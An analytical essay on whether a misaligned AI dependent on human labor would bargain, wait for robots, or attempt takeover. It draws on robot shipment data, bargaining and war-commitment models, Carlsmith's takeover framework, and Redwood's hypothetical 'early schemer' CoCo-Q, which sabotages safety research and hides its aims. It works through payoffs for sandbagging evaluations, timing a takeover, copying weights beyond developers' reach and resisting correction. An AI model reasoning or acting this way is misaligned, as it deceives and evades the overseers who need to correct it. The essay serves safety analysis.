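### How fast is the need for people shrinking?

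Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That is 9 percent more than a year earlier, and at that rate the number doubles about every eight years. The federation expects yearly installations to rise from just over 600,000 in 2025 to 806,000 in 2029. Most of these robots are arms that repeat a programmed motion in a fixed place, so they can weld car bodies very well but can't go to a failed pump.

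Humanoid robots come closer to a general substitute for workers, and their numbers are growing much faster. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 and predicted over 50,000 for the full year, about three times the 2025 total. By the end of September, the firm's count had passed 38,000, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report with a much higher figure for the first half, so the two counts probably use different definitions of a humanoid.

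Few of these robots do the work a dependent AI needs. In Counterpoint's figures for the first half, more than 60 percent went to entertainment, research and training-data collection. Only 18 percent, or about 4,000 machines, went to manufacturing and logistics.

Suppose an AI needs 40 million workers and each humanoid could replace one of them. If yearly shipments kept tripling from 50,000, the total would pass 40 million in 2032. If they only doubled each year, that would happen in 2035. Neither date is a forecast, because today's humanoids can't replace workers one for one. UBTech, a large Chinese manufacturer, says its Walker S2 is 30 to 50 percent as productive as a human, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes and checking quality (Ngo 2026, *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans*). The company is aiming for 80 percent, according to MERICS, a China research institute.

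A trial at a car plant gives some idea of what one humanoid robot can do day after day. BMW Group reports that a Figure 02 robot, whose only task was to place sheet-metal parts precisely for welding, moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours, or one every 50 seconds. BMW also says the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday for ten months. That schedule would total more than 2,000 hours, so either the robot was idle for much of the time or it didn't start working full shifts until well into the trial.

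Doing one task for months is easier for a robot than finishing a long job without a mistake. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) names compounding errors as one reason robots that perform well in demonstrations fail in use. If a repair takes 100 steps and a robot gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it will finish without an error only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, the figure rises to 90 percent. A human technician makes mistakes too, but she usually notices them and tries again. Agia studies ways for robots to detect that they are about to fail, which would let them correct themselves too.

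Robots in laboratories often succeed far less than 99 percent of the time. *Foresight* (2026) gives success rates between 8 and 65 percent for robot arms on tasks such as placing a toy brick. The experiments were designed to test a failure detector, which requires failures, so they are weak evidence about the best robots. But industry executives quoted in *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026) say that humanoids struggle when a task departs from their programmed routine, and most repairs begin with such a departure.

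Robots have started to enter the industries that matter most to an AI. Texas Instruments has bought Walker S2 robots for its chip plants, according to MERICS. Foxconn is considering humanoids for a new Houston factory that makes AI servers, but it hasn't confirmed which robots or how many, according to the trade site IIoT World. Chip plants have clean rooms, and the same site describes a 14-week trial in a pharmaceutical clean room, where a walking robot on patrol found faults 73 percent faster and cut human visits by 89 percent. The evidence for power stations is weaker. In August a humanoid called Tien Kung 3.0 demonstrated a power facility inspection, but only at a trade show.

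When a robot finds a fault, someone still has to repair it. If robots take over carrying and inspection first and repair last, the AI could need millions fewer workers while the people who repair its most complicated machines keep nearly all their leverage. The figures from 2026 don't show whether the AI will stop needing those people within ten years, as Cotra expects, or in about fifty, as Lee does.

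### How much independence is too much?

Mohseni's model also shows how far an AI's dependence on people can fall before trade stops protecting them. People and an AI divide one unit of resources, which stands for all land, energy and materials. People get a share x and the AI keeps the rest, 1 − x. The AI doesn't care about people, so it gives them resources only in return for their help.

The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep if people stopped helping. At θ = 0 it can produce nothing without them, and at θ = 1 it loses nothing when they stop. If κ is the AI's output per unit of resources, it produces κ(1 − x) when it pays people a large enough share to keep them working. If it keeps everything and does without them, it produces κθ. Paying them is therefore worthwhile only if

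κ(1 − x) > κθ, or x < 1 − θ

The AI will never give people a larger share than the part of its output that depends on them.

Mohseni uses x_h for the share of resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI. He measures their well-being as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share and s is how productively they use it. Before AI, people had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so their well-being was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI technology raises s to 4, they reach the same level when 4x = 1, so x_h is 1/4, or 0.25.

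The AI's payment must also cover x̄, the share that keeps human workers, institutions and infrastructure going. Trade can leave both sides better off only if

θ < 1 − (the larger of x̄ and x_h)

With s = 4, trade can be enough only while θ is below 0.75, if sustaining human labor takes no more than a quarter of all resources. If it took 30 percent, the limit would be 0.70.

The table shows the best people could hope for at different levels of independence. It assumes that the AI would produce 100 with all the resources and everyone's help, and that sustaining human labor takes 5 percent.

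| Independence (θ) | AI's output without people | Upper limit on people's share | People's well-being at that limit, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20 | 80 percent | 152 percent |
| 0.50 | 50 | 50 percent | 137 percent |
| 0.75 | 75 | 25 percent | 100 percent |
| 0.90 | 90 | 10 percent | 52 percent |
| 1.00 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The AI's capability, κ, cancels out of the condition. An AI that becomes ten times as productive gains ten times as much whether it works with people or without them, so the comparison stays the same. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much of AI's labor, chips and power still requires people, as well as how capable AI systems are.

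Progress can also help people in this model. If s rose to 10, they would need only a tenth of the resources, and trade could protect them until θ reached 0.90. The outcome then depends on whether robots raise θ faster than other technologies reduce the land and energy people need to live well.

The table shows upper limits, and people may get much less. An AI with all the bargaining power would pay only enough to keep people working, or enough to match their fallback payoff if that is higher. If a conflict would cost people half of their former well-being, they could end up with only the remaining half, even when the AI can't produce anything without them. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions. Trade could have left both sides better off in 62 percent of them but did so in only 37 percent, and the AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the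 ranges he chose and are not probabilities. Competition between several AIs for human partners would raise people's share toward the limit, but AIs that are copies of one model might bargain as a single party.

People could also protect themselves by threatening to damage the AI. At θ = 0.90 and a needed share of 0.25, the threat would have to be worth more than 15 percent of the AI's full output. Being able to destroy 20 units out of 100 would be enough, but if the AI's output grew to 1,000 and people could still destroy only 20, the threat would fall to 2 percent. Trade under such a threat would no longer benefit both sides, since the AI would do better if people didn't exist.

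Several of the model's assumptions could fail. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that independence rises as AI becomes more capable, and he accepts that θ need not reach 1 if new tasks for people keep appearing. This version of the model also assumes that the AI puts no value on human welfare. An AI that cared somewhat about people would leave them more than trade requires.

Another weakness is treating independence as a single number, when it depends on how long people stay away. An AI could do almost entirely without the world's chip engineers for a month, but not for ten years. So it could look nearly independent in a short test and still need a great deal of human labor to survive.

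### Would an AI that needs nobody leave people alone?

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, argues in a 2024 essay that an AI that doesn't need humans also has less reason to harm them. Satisfying people takes few resources if all they want is a good standard of living, so an AI with limited goals could let them live that way.

Mohseni agrees with part of this. If the AI can get everything it wants without touching what people have, people lose nothing when bargaining fails. They lose only if the AI wants the same things they do, and it could get those things without attacking anyone. An AI that could outbid everyone for farmland and electricity would make people poorer through ordinary purchases.

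Landlords in the Scottish Highlands were in roughly this position. Clan chiefs had long valued their tenants as fighting men, but after the failed rising of 1745–46 the British government broke the chiefs' military power. Their successors found that sheep paid better than tenants. In the early nineteenth century the managers of the Sutherland estate evicted thousands of people from inland valleys and moved many of them to small plots on the coast, where they were supposed to live by fishing. The landlords had no quarrel with these families, but they wanted the land and no longer needed the people who lived on it.

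Barnett's argument therefore depends on whether the AI's appetite for resources has a limit, which nobody knows. Mohseni adds that people might want the ability to correct an AI in addition to a comfortable life. An AI that values even a modest goal has a reason to resist correction, and that reason grows stronger as correction becomes more effective. In his model, people who want this control need an AI that cares about them to some degree, however cheap their food and housing are.

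### Why the side losing strength may act first

If people expect to be weaker later, they have a reason to confront the AI now. The political scientist James Fearon explained the logic in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fighting destroys things both sides want, so both should prefer a settlement that gives each what it could expect from a fight, without the damage. Fearon gives three reasons they might still fight. Each side may hide what it knows about its own strength, they may be unable to divide what they want, or one side may be unable to credibly promise to keep the deal.

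The third reason applies when power is shifting. In May 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the foreign minister that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight before then. Russia couldn't credibly promise not to use its new army. War began that summer, and it ended both the German and Russian empires.

A small example shows how both sides can lose. People and an AI divide an income of 100 this year and 100 next year. A showdown in either year destroys a fifth of the income still to come, and the winner takes the rest. People have an 80 percent chance of winning this year but only 20 percent next year, because the AI will have more robots by then.

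If people force a showdown now, they can expect 0.8 × 160 = 128. If they wait, they can get at most all 100 of this year's income. A showdown next year would be worth only 0.2 × 80 = 16 to them, so an AI that gives no more than it has to would offer them 16 then. Waiting is therefore worth at most 116, and people choose the showdown. The AI can expect only 32 from the showdown. It would have received 84 if people had waited, even after giving them all of this year's income.

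Both would do better if people got 70 in each year, which would give people 140 in total and the AI 60. But once next year comes, the AI could offer 16 instead of 70, and people would have no good way to make it hand over the difference. They can see this in advance, so a promise of 70 next year is worthless to them. The same commitment problem makes an engineer doubt a bonus payable after robots can run her plant, but here it can start a conflict.

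The speed of the change matters a great deal. If people still had a 60 percent chance next year, a showdown would then be worth 48 to them. Waiting could bring them up to 148, so they would have no need to fight now. Robert Powell, another political scientist, explained in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the danger comes from shifts so large and fast that the side gaining strength can't concede enough in advance to make up for the other side's later losses. Rapid progress in robotics would therefore both weaken workers and make an early confrontation more likely.

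Mohseni applies this to a decision by people to halt the move to more independent AI. In his example, when the AI doesn't care about people, they halt in 65 percent of the later situations he considers, even though continuing on suitable terms would be better for both them and the AI. When the AI cares moderately about them, they halt in 86 percent, because it gives them such a good deal at first that they have more to lose by going on. The halts disappear only when the AI's care is nearly perfect.

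People would also need to know when to act. If they would halt any AI they knew to be very capable, a capable AI has a reason to do badly on tests, so a poor result wouldn't show whether an AI is weak. Suppose the AI values being allowed to continue at 100 and evaluators catch 30 percent of AIs that underperform on purpose. Underperforming then has an expected value of 70, and the AI gains by it unless the effort outweighs that. An aligned AI would have the same reason to underperform if it thought it could do good by continuing, so catching an AI doing this wouldn't prove that it is hostile.

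Millions of robots are harder to hide than an ability. Mines, factories and power lines are visible, and a government could count how many of them run without people. The AI could still make its robots seem clumsier than they are, so the government would have to test them without the AI's help or with a different AI in control.

Ordinary workers can't easily act early on their own. A repair crew that quits years before robots are ready loses its wages, and the AI has time to hire another crew. It is mostly governments and AI companies that could act early, by stopping the construction of robot factories or restricting chips. But they also have reasons to delay, since robots are profitable and a country that halts may fall behind one that doesn't.

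### What waiting costs an AI

The AI system that works in a power company today may not exist by the time robots can run the power station, although the discussion so far has treated "the AI" as one party that grows stronger every year. Its developer may retrain it with different goals or replace it, investigators may discover what it is planning, or a rival's AI may take control first. In each case, an AI that waited would have helped bring about a future in which it has no part.

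The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a framework for deciding when an AI would try to take over. The AI must be able to make and carry out long plans, and understand the world well enough to see that a takeover is possible. It must also care about results that come late enough for a takeover to be useful. An AI that intends to wait for robots has to care about what happens many years from now, and few of the tasks companies give AI extend that far into the future.

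In Carlsmith's account, whether an AI with such goals tries to take over depends on how much it would gain from success, how likely success is, how bad failure would be, how strongly it objects to the means (such as lying or killing), and how satisfied it would be without trying. He thinks the classic arguments for AI takeover rely heavily on the assumption that success would be easy. If an AI were nearly certain to win, it would hardly need to consider the other factors, but an AI that still needs millions of people to keep its power on has to consider all of them.

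Suppose success is worth 100 to an AI and failure is worth 0. The AI has a 10 percent chance of succeeding if it tries now, while it depends on people, and a 90 percent chance if it waits five years, when robots can replace them. A safe arrangement with people, under which it gives up the attempt, would be worth 20.

| Yearly chance that the AI is gone | Value of trying now | Value of waiting five years | Best choice |
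|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 | 53 | Wait |
| 20 percent | 10 | 29 | Wait |
| 40 percent | 10 | 7 | The safe arrangement |
| 60 percent | 10 | 1 | The safe arrangement |

The safe arrangement becomes the AI's best choice once its yearly chance of removal passes about 26 percent. Without that arrangement, an AI facing a 40 percent chance would do better to attempt a takeover now than to wait. Replacing models quickly therefore removes the benefit of waiting, but it can also push a model to act before it is replaced. The Bahriyya killed Turanshah because they feared a similar removal.

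AI models are currently in service only briefly. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT less than two years after releasing it. On Cotra's forecast, a model released today would probably have to outlast several generations of successors before robots could replace its workers.

The successors might share the present model's goals, in which case it would lose little by being retired. It could then act like a member of a dynasty who works for a throne his grandson will occupy. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* argues that an AI may not be able to count on this. Two misaligned models may well have picked up different goals in training, and a developer could make this more likely by changing the training data between them. A model that tried to give a successor its own goals would have to do so secretly, and its developers had already failed to instill the goals they intended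 even though they could work openly. It also couldn't agree on a reward with a successor that doesn't exist yet. An AI that cares about its own survival, rather than some wider goal, gains nothing from a successor's victory.

### Deals with an AI that expects to be replaced

Researchers at Redwood Research use the term "early schemer" for a misaligned AI that hides its aims but has no more than about a 1 percent chance of ending up with significant control over the future. They describe a hypothetical example, CoCo-Q, which automates software engineering at an AI company in March 2028. It finds security holes in its data center and sometimes sabotages safety research, but it never sees a plan worth the risk. In December the company deploys a stronger successor, CoCo-R, which later takes over. CoCo-Q gains nothing by waiting, and the people at the company never learn that it was misaligned.

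The company and CoCo-Q could both have gained from a deal. The company would offer to pay into a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, since an AI can't own property or sue. In return, CoCo-Q would show how it is misaligned, stop its sabotage, report the security holes and describe any secret signals its copies use to cooperate. The trustees could spend some of the money once the company had confirmed that the AI was keeping its side of the deal. They would invest most of it until better tools could show whether the AI had been honest.

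People have an advantage over CoCo-R in bidding for CoCo-Q's help, because they are already there and can negotiate openly. They might not need to offer much. An AI that wants a comfortable existence, or that cares about animal welfare, could get most of what it wants from a small part of the world's resources. Even an AI with unlimited aims might prefer a guaranteed gain to a tiny chance of getting everything.

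But CoCo-Q would have to trust people, who could break their promise once it had told them everything. It would be in a worse position than a worker who doubts an AI's promise, because it may not remember the negotiation, while the people involved will. Companies also train models on invented documents, so it could suspect that the offer is a test. Redwood suggests that companies build a record of paying immediately for help they can check right away, and that they set up the foundation before they need it. This might work for modest requests, but an AI seems less likely to confess to sabotage in exchange for payment from a foundation that has never paid anyone.

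Such a deal would also help workers. An earlier model that revealed how its successors were likely to behave could give workers a reason to stop work while stopping still mattered. Time would then favor people in one respect, because each new model that expects to be replaced is another that might reveal this. People can also use that time to develop better ways of checking what AI systems want.

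An AI with a secure future has much less reason to accept. It might have copied its weights to a computer its developer can't reach, or be so central to a company that nobody dares to replace it. For such an AI, the main drawback of waiting is the risk that a rival gets robots first.

### Horses, mules and the tractor

Horses and mules are the usual example of a workforce that stopped being needed. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to them in 1983, and Mohseni uses them to answer people who expect unequal partnerships to last. Around 1915, the United States had about 26 million horses and mules. They pulled plows, wagons and delivery carts, and every sizable farm needed them. By 1960, tractors and trucks had replaced most of them, and about 3 million were left.

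The decline took more than forty years. The first cheap tractors could plow a field but were no good for weeding between rows of growing corn, so farmers who bought one usually kept some of their horses. In 1924 International Harvester brought out the Farmall, which could also drive between the rows, and a farmer who bought one could sell the rest of his team. Until then, that last task had kept horses on the farm, much as Lee expects the last 1 percent of a job to keep people at a mine.

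Feeding these animals took about a quarter of the country's cropland. In Mohseni's terms, this was the share that farmers had to give up to sustain the labor they needed. As tractors spread, farmers used the land to feed people and cattle instead. Breeders produced fewer foals, and many older animals went to slaughter. No one had to dislike horses for this to happen. Several million horses live in the United States today, mostly because people enjoy riding them. Mohseni similarly expects that once an AI no longer needs people, it will provide for them only if it cares about them.

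But horses never had any leverage. American farming depended on them almost completely in 1900, yet they got only their feed in return, because they couldn't organize a strike or foresee that tractors would replace them. Farmers also owned them and decided how many would be born. People own the land, the factories and the AI systems, and they have governments and armies. This puts them in a much stronger position than horses were, unless they hand these things over before the robots arrive.

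Human workers can also see their replacement coming. A dependent AI needs them to build the robots that would end its dependence, and they could refuse, whereas horses could not refuse to haul steel for a tractor factory. The workers would have this leverage early enough to matter, years before the last repair job disappears. But they would have to give up good wages to use it, and many of them will be building robots for ordinary companies that have no hostile AI behind them.
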